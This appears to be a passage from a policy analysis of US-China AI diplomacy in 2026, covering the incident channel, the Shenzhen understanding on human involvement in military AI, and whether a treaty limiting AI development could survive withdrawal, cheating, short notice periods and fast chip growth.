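### The dialogue and the incident channel

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found previously unknown software weaknesses and that the company would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this announcement the turning point for reviving talks with China. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the two countries would "set up a protocol" of best practices to keep AI models away from non-state groups. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders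 had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue."

Officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. American officials announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

Each government published its own list of results on 26 September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), said the countries had "established" a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and had agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) was almost identical.

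The most visible difference was over what to call the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and the White House said he and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. China's list did not mention this and kept the term AI. The disagreement is harmless in itself, but it would matter if lawyers had to decide what a commitment covered, because many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, whereas the administration uses it for AI in general.

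Neither list included any limit on building or using AI. Both sides also promised to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication, but Xinhua gave no date beyond "as soon as possible." In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of a Beijing think tank saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability between the countries more durable. A channel that officials use routinely might outlast the friendship between two leaders, but it first has to be built and staffed.

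By mid-November, there was no public sign that this had happened. Bessent said either country should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving one of its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government could technically keep this commitment just by answering calls. The harder test would come if an American model caused damage in China and Washington had to decide how much to reveal.

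### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the annual summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He also said the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions," and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

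Those versions differ in scope. The first would cover every military decision made with AI, possibly including cases where a defensive system shoots down an incoming drone, so the United States might have to give up weapons it wants. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but did not require a person to approve each shot. The other versions cover only major operations, which people already order, so the United States might not have to change anything.

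China's published account doesn't help in choosing between them. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control." It mentions neither military decisions nor an agreement about them. Chinese officials may have accepted the idea in conversation without wanting to publish it, or Bessent may have taken a general remark by Xi as agreement to something more specific. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

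In the same interview, Bessent said that competition between the countries would not affect the understanding, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models. These positions are compatible as long as keeping humans involved does not put either military at much of a disadvantage. If one side came to believe that removing people from decisions would win battles, the understanding would be seriously tested for the first time, and no agreed text defines what would count as breaking it.

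The Shenzhen understanding is therefore the weakest of the three with China. Like the Iran deal, it is not legally binding, but it also has no published terms, so China could deny ever agreeing to it.

### Is restraint on AI a party issue?

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Trump has been willing to make limited arrangements with Xi while rejecting worldwide rules.

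On 23 September 2026, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen asked Trump to seek a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use advanced models. In their letter, described in IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they called for technical ways to check compliance and compared the task with nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. Five days earlier, a group of House Democrats had written in favor of sustained talks on AI safety.

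No Republican senator was among the 17, and they made up well under half of the Senate's Democrats. Democrats are also divided on whether to soften policy toward China. Their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, was pressing Trump at the same time to restrict China's access to American chips. Export controls can coexist with safety cooperation, and Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, wants both tighter controls and cooperation. But China may see less reason to accept limits on its models from a country that is also trying to keep it behind.

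Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, which will give the senators behind the letter more influence over hearings and spending. Those senators can't make Trump negotiate, and they will still need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority a treaty needs in the Senate.

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate advanced AI: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Their main provisions are domestic, and none would approve an agreement with China or restrict a president's power to leave one.

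Such a law could still support an international promise indirectly. If Congress required tests of advanced models, a president could promise China that American companies would run them, and the requirement would remain in force under a later president who disliked the promise. Biden's reporting requirement lacked this protection because it depended on an executive order. But none of these proposals is law, and Trump could veto any that Congress passed.

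The parties clearly disagree about binding rules for AI companies and about global governance. A Republican administration repealed Biden's order on its first day, fulfilling a campaign promise. The parties seem less divided over preventing accidents with China. A Democratic president made the nuclear statement, and a Republican one agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. Werbach also sees the two administrations as having more in common on substance than their rhetoric suggests.

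Not all Republicans share Trump's dislike of regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. But Republicans in Congress have not yet had to vote on an AI agreement with China, and they may be more willing to accept a dialogue from Trump than from a Democrat. The Iran deal became a partisan issue once a president asked the country to accept specific terms, and no president has yet done that for AI.

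## How far the record applies to an AI agreement

We can test the fourth premise only by comparing a possible AI agreement with past agreements. The most demanding agreement would limit AI development itself, for example by banning the training of models above a certain size. The dialogue and incident channel with China require far less of either government.

### How a limit on AI would differ

Breakout is a dash from an agreed limit to the capability that the agreement forbids.

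| Agreement | Gain from leaving first | Speed of breakout | Verification | Role of private firms | Who loses if the other side quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Small | Years | Satellites can see silos and radars | Contractors | The side whose missiles face the new defense |
| INF Treaty | Moderate | Months to years | Launchers visible, range disputed | Contractors | Countries within range |
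| Open Skies Treaty | Small | None | Members could see flights refused | Very small | Countries without good satellites |
| Iran nuclear deal | Leverage for the United States, bomb material for Iran | A year or more for Iran | International inspectors | Needed to deliver sanctions relief | Iran first, then those who wanted the limits |
| Paris Agreement | Small | None | Emissions reports | Produce much of the emissions | Everyone, slowly |
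| Limit on AI development | Possibly very large | Weeks or months | Chips countable, their use and research much less so | Own the chips and do the research | The side with fewer chips, and everyone after an accident |

The United States gained only a modest military advantage from leaving the ABM Treaty, since it built few interceptors. The first country to leave an AI agreement might gain much more, especially if AI can speed up AI research. *MAD problem* (2026), an Economist article, reports that some American technologists expect whoever first builds a self-improving model to gain an enormous strategic advantage. Chinese experts tend to regard AI as a source of economic growth, more like nuclear power than a nuclear weapon.

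Against that gain, a government would have to weigh the danger of restarting the race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe. In simplified form, a government gains by leaving if:

G > r × L

Here G is the expected gain from getting ahead, r is the added probability of catastrophe once the race resumes, and L is the loss a catastrophe would cause. Suppose G is 5 and L is 100. A president who puts r at 0.1 expects a loss of 10 from leaving, which is more than the gain of 5, and stays. A successor who puts r at 0.01 expects a loss of only 1 and leaves, even if neither the technology nor the rival's conduct has changed. The numbers are invented to illustrate a real disagreement. Presidents of both parties agreed about what a nuclear missile could do, but they may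 not agree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

Breakout would also take less time than the year or more that Iran would have needed under the nuclear deal. A data center that runs existing AI models for customers can often be used to train new ones, so a country with enough chips could start training almost at once.

Verification is the most disputed of these differences. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement that tries to get around this by monitoring chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent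 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

Large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors could count. Research is much harder to monitor, and a better algorithm can do the same work with fewer chips. The draft therefore bans some research too, and relies on interviews, embedded auditors and whistleblowers to detect it. It estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough that intelligence agencies could plausibly track them. But inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. Missile limits were not always easy to verify either, since Washington and Moscow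 argued for years about how far Russia's 9M729 missile could fly.

Private companies matter more to an AI agreement than to any arms treaty. A missile manufacturer builds what its government orders, whereas AI companies own the chips, employ the researchers and make money by improving their models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Investors who had paid for that equipment would have a strong reason to press a president to leave an agreement that prevented its use for training better models.

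For now, China also has more to fear from an American exit than the United States has from a Chinese one. McGuire estimates in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China is eight months behind the United States and will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. If the United States left an agreement, it could resume the race with far more chips than China.

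The fourth premise is only partly right. An AI limit would resemble the arms treaties in that one side's exit would release the other, but a country would gain more by leaving and could leave faster, so the risk of withdrawal may be higher than the record suggests. Both sides would have a reason to stay, because an accident could harm everyone, including the country that left. That reason is not enough by itself, since climate change also threatens everyone and the United States left the Paris Agreement twice.

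### What a notice period is worth

A notice period protects a rival if the country leaving needs longer than that period to build anything dangerous. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships. The limits stayed in force for two more years, and Japan's first new battleship, the Yamato, did not enter service until December 1941.

AI hardware changes much faster. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Over t months, it therefore grows by a factor of:

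2^(t/9)

| Notice period | Growth in computing power sold per quarter | Share of all AI computing power sold during the notice period |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 37 percent |
| 12 months | 2.5 times | 60 percent |

The last column assumes that sales, and therefore the total ever sold, have always grown at this rate. On that assumption, by the end of a one-year notice period, more than half of the world's AI computing power would have been sold after the withdrawal was announced.

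A six-month notice period would protect a rival less under an AI agreement than it did under the ABM Treaty, because the leaving country could do most of its preparation during the wait. After leaving the ABM Treaty, the United States still had to dig silos and build interceptors. If an AI agreement limited training but not the purchase of chips, the leaving country could lawfully fill its data centers during the notice period and start training the day the limits ended. A longer period would give the rival more time to respond, but also give the leaving country more time to prepare. Six months is also a large part of the eight-month American lead that McGuire estimates, whereas in 2002 it made almost no difference to the balance between American and Russian forces.

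The growth figure leaves out several things, some of which make the problem look smaller. The rival can also buy chips during the notice period. If one country starts with 100 units of computing power and the other with 2, and both multiply their computing power by 2.5, they end with 250 and 5. The ratio stays the same, but the gap widens from 98 to 245. The figure is also worldwide, so it does not show which country gets the chips or has the electricity to run them.

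Growth may also slow. Epoch AI reports that annual growth has already fallen from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold, and that signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. The latest data do not yet include sales of Nvidia's newest chips. An agreement that controlled chip production could slow growth much more.

On the other hand, raw computing power understates what newer chips can do. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Measures of computing power also omit better training methods, which could help a country that leaves the agreement even if it bought no chips.

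### Exit terms in a draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would last indefinitely. Its Article XV has the familiar supreme-interests clause but requires twelve months' notice, twice what the ABM and INF treaties required. Unlike those treaties, it would also require the leaving state to surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips during the notice period. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal provisions.

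The draft would also let its members use force against a state that had left. If they had credible evidence that any country was trying to build superintelligence, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its facilities. The members would agree in advance not to treat such actions as aggression.

Under these terms, Bush could still have left the ABM Treaty by citing missiles in third countries. But leaving would have defeated his purpose if it had meant giving up American interceptors and radars. A president in that position might violate the agreement instead. The Bush administration did wait until it could leave lawfully, but it had to wait only six months.

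The Open Skies case is more encouraging, because the Trump administration observed the waiting period in the treaty even though it ignored the one Congress had set. That is some reason to put exit terms in the agreement itself. With twelve months' notice, the exit would have taken effect on 22 May 2021, and Biden would have had four months to cancel it. However, if the outgoing president had already disabled American chips under the draft's surrender terms, a successor who cancelled the exit could not get them back. A year's notice also would not give a successor time to cancel if the president gave it early in a term, as Trump did with the second Paris exit.

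The Iran deal had no notice period, and its only automatic penalty was for Iranian violations. The draft's terms are more even-handed because they apply to any state that leaves, but they would be hard to enforce against a superpower. In 2018 the European governments could not even protect their own companies from American sanctions, and no coalition would lightly bomb data centers in a country with nuclear weapons. The draft's executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, could order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues concede that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite United Nations sanctions.

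They also mention stronger measures that the draft does not adopt. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently shut down its chips. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Countries could also put important data centers in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner withdrew. This last idea has a rough precedent in the enriched uranium that Iran shipped to Russia. All three measures would make leaving harder, but a shutdown switch would also let a rival disable a country's AI systems in a crisis. Few governments would accept that risk unless they feared uncontrolled AI even more.

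### Would the United States leave, or would China cheat?

The withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal are the strongest evidence against relying on American promises, because neither was a response to a violation of the agreement. China could stop a promising line of research in return for American restraint, and a new president could then end the bargain.

The best reply to doubts about American promises is that a promise can be worth having even if it may not last. Russia agreed to extend New START in 2021, after the United States had left three arms treaties, because five more years of limits were useful to it. A two-year halt to a dangerous kind of AI training could be useful to China in the same way. This holds only if the halt does not leave China much worse off when it ends, which is harder to ensure when the United States has far more chips.

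Dodge and Hochberg have almost the opposite worry. They argue that American companies would obey an AI agreement because American courts and agencies would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is behind in AI models and hardware, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down. They compare the violations they expect from China with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet cheating during the Cold War.

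The INF case gives their argument some support, since Russia cheated while the United States complied. But American rules bind companies only while they are in force, and Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) notes that agencies had already finished most of the order's tasks, but that the policies based on it then became subject to review.

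Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also depends on the United States denying China chips, cloud computing and manufacturing tools, which they consider very difficult. They admit that current enforcement has serious gaps. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Denial will not work well unless governments learn to track chips, and they could use much of the same knowledge to verify an agreement with China.

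The two worries are compatible. The United States may comply carefully with an agreement and later withdraw from it, and China may remain a party but cheat. An agreement would therefore need both inspections to deal with Chinese cheating and exit terms to deal with American withdrawal.

### Talking without signing

Some critics would avoid the problem by not making binding promises. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market think tank R Street before the Beijing summit of May 2026, recommends talks and crisis channels but no formal limits. It cites two historical warnings. Japan's exit from the naval treaty left the remaining members with navies shaped by limits that Japan no longer observed, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program. R Street expects AI to present both dangers because compliant research is hard to tell from cheating.

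The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, so its failure is evidence against unverified bans but much weaker evidence against verified ones. Training compute is a rough equivalent of naval tonnage, though algorithms can make it a misleading measure. Informal promises have their own weakness, because the parties may never agree on what they promised, as with the Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

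Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, takes a position between those of R Street and treaty supporters. He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, and proposes that each country improve safety for its own reasons while sharing some methods and information. For example, they might share a technique that made models 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. Such cooperation would survive an American exit fairly well because neither side would give up anything in return for the other's promise. However, it would do little to restrain a government that had decided to race, and Sheehan accepts that it might not be enough.

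### Chinese doubts about a stronger partner

Chinese distrust also has causes other than American withdrawals. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century have made officials wary of any deal that could lock the country into second place. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the journalist David Rennie recalled Zhao telling him that China believes winners write the rules. McGuire adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

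China's refusal to join nuclear talks fits this account. When the first Trump administration sought a three-way limit with Russia, the United States had about 3,800 active warheads and China may have had fewer than 300 in operation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). A freeze would have kept China's arsenal much smaller than America's. Some Chinese experts also saw American exits as a way to pressure China. Zheng Yu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences suggested in China-US Focus in 2019 that the United States might have left the INF Treaty partly to draw China into a new nuclear agreement.

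The weaker side often has the most to gain from a limit. Russia sought limits on missile defense during the New START talks because it feared being left behind. An equal ceiling on American and Chinese training runs would restrain American companies more, since they have more chips. China has also publicly called for cooperation on AI, and its diplomats have suggested a pause in development. Some American experts think these proposals are insincere, and at the 2024 talks in Geneva the Chinese delegation reportedly refused to discuss safety until the United States lifted its chip controls.

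To make an agreement attractive to China, McGuire would tighten those controls until the American lead reached 18 to 24 months. China might then accept limits on itself to restrain the United States. But China would face the same problem Iran did. A country that signs to escape sanctions or export controls needs to believe they will not return, and China would know that a later president could restore them.

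### Remedies that the cases suggest

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could promise not to overpower its rivals with advanced AI, distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees." A costly signal reveals what a government intends or changes its incentives. A foreclosure guarantee makes it difficult or impossible to break the promise. Most practical remedies would combine the two, and all of them have failed at least once.

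The Chemical Weapons Convention, which began with support from both parties and outlasted several changes of president, supports seeking a two-thirds Senate vote on an AI agreement. The ABM Treaty weakens the case, because Senate approval did not stop Bush from withdrawing. A vote would usefully show that an AI agreement had support in both parties when it began, but it would not make that support last. Congress also could not safely rely on a law against withdrawal, because the executive branch disregarded the waiting period Congress had set for leaving the Open Skies Treaty.

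Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles it banned over the same few years while inspecting each other, so neither had to disarm first. The June 2026 memorandum with Iran also paired the two sides' steps, and it collapsed within a month. Simultaneous steps limit what each side loses if the other stops, but they give neither side a new reason to continue. They would suit matching AI measures, such as inspections of one large data center in each country, better than an exchange of different kinds of concessions.

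Short, renewable terms let governments revise limits as the technology changes, and they give a president who doubts an agreement a reason to wait for it to expire instead of withdrawing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START perhaps the closest precedent for an AI limit. START had a 15-year term that the parties could extend by five years. New START provides evidence both for and against renewable terms. Biden could extend it without a new Senate vote, but it later expired without a successor. Experts quoted in The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026) saw little chance of bringing China into a replacement soon.

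Frequent renewals also make an agreement more likely to lapse. If each annual renewal had a 90 percent chance of success, the agreement would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten of them. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by continuing automatically unless a party objected. A president would then have to act to end it, whereas the Iran deal required presidents to keep renewing sanctions waivers.

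Delivering benefits early protects the recipient only if the other side cannot take them back. The best argument for this remedy is the 2015 deal, under which Iran acted first and then lost most of its sanctions relief. But under the 2026 memorandum, Iran could sell oil early and soon lost American authorization to do so.

For AI, advanced chips are the obvious benefit that China could keep, but many Americans would oppose providing them. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary argues that the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for Chinese safety commitments. Once China had the chips, it would have less reason to honor those commitments, and the chips would help it break out of the deal. Shared safety tests or warnings about dangerous models would be less risky to give, though China would value them less.

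**Limits that take time to undo.** The most encouraging precedent is the destruction of American chemical weapons, which a later president cannot reverse by leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iran's nuclear program shows the risk of relying on such limits. Because Iran had kept its knowledge and some of its equipment, it needed less than two years to go from the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal to 60 percent enrichment.

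Chips would be even easier to replace. If governments destroyed half of the world's AI computing power, new sales would replace it in a little over five months, assuming that sales have always doubled every nine months and continue to do so. Destroying chips would therefore gain little time unless the agreement also controlled the factories that make them. There are few of these factories and they take years to build, so limits on them would be harder to reverse quickly than limits on training. Such limits would also be harder to negotiate, because many of the most important factories are in Taiwan.
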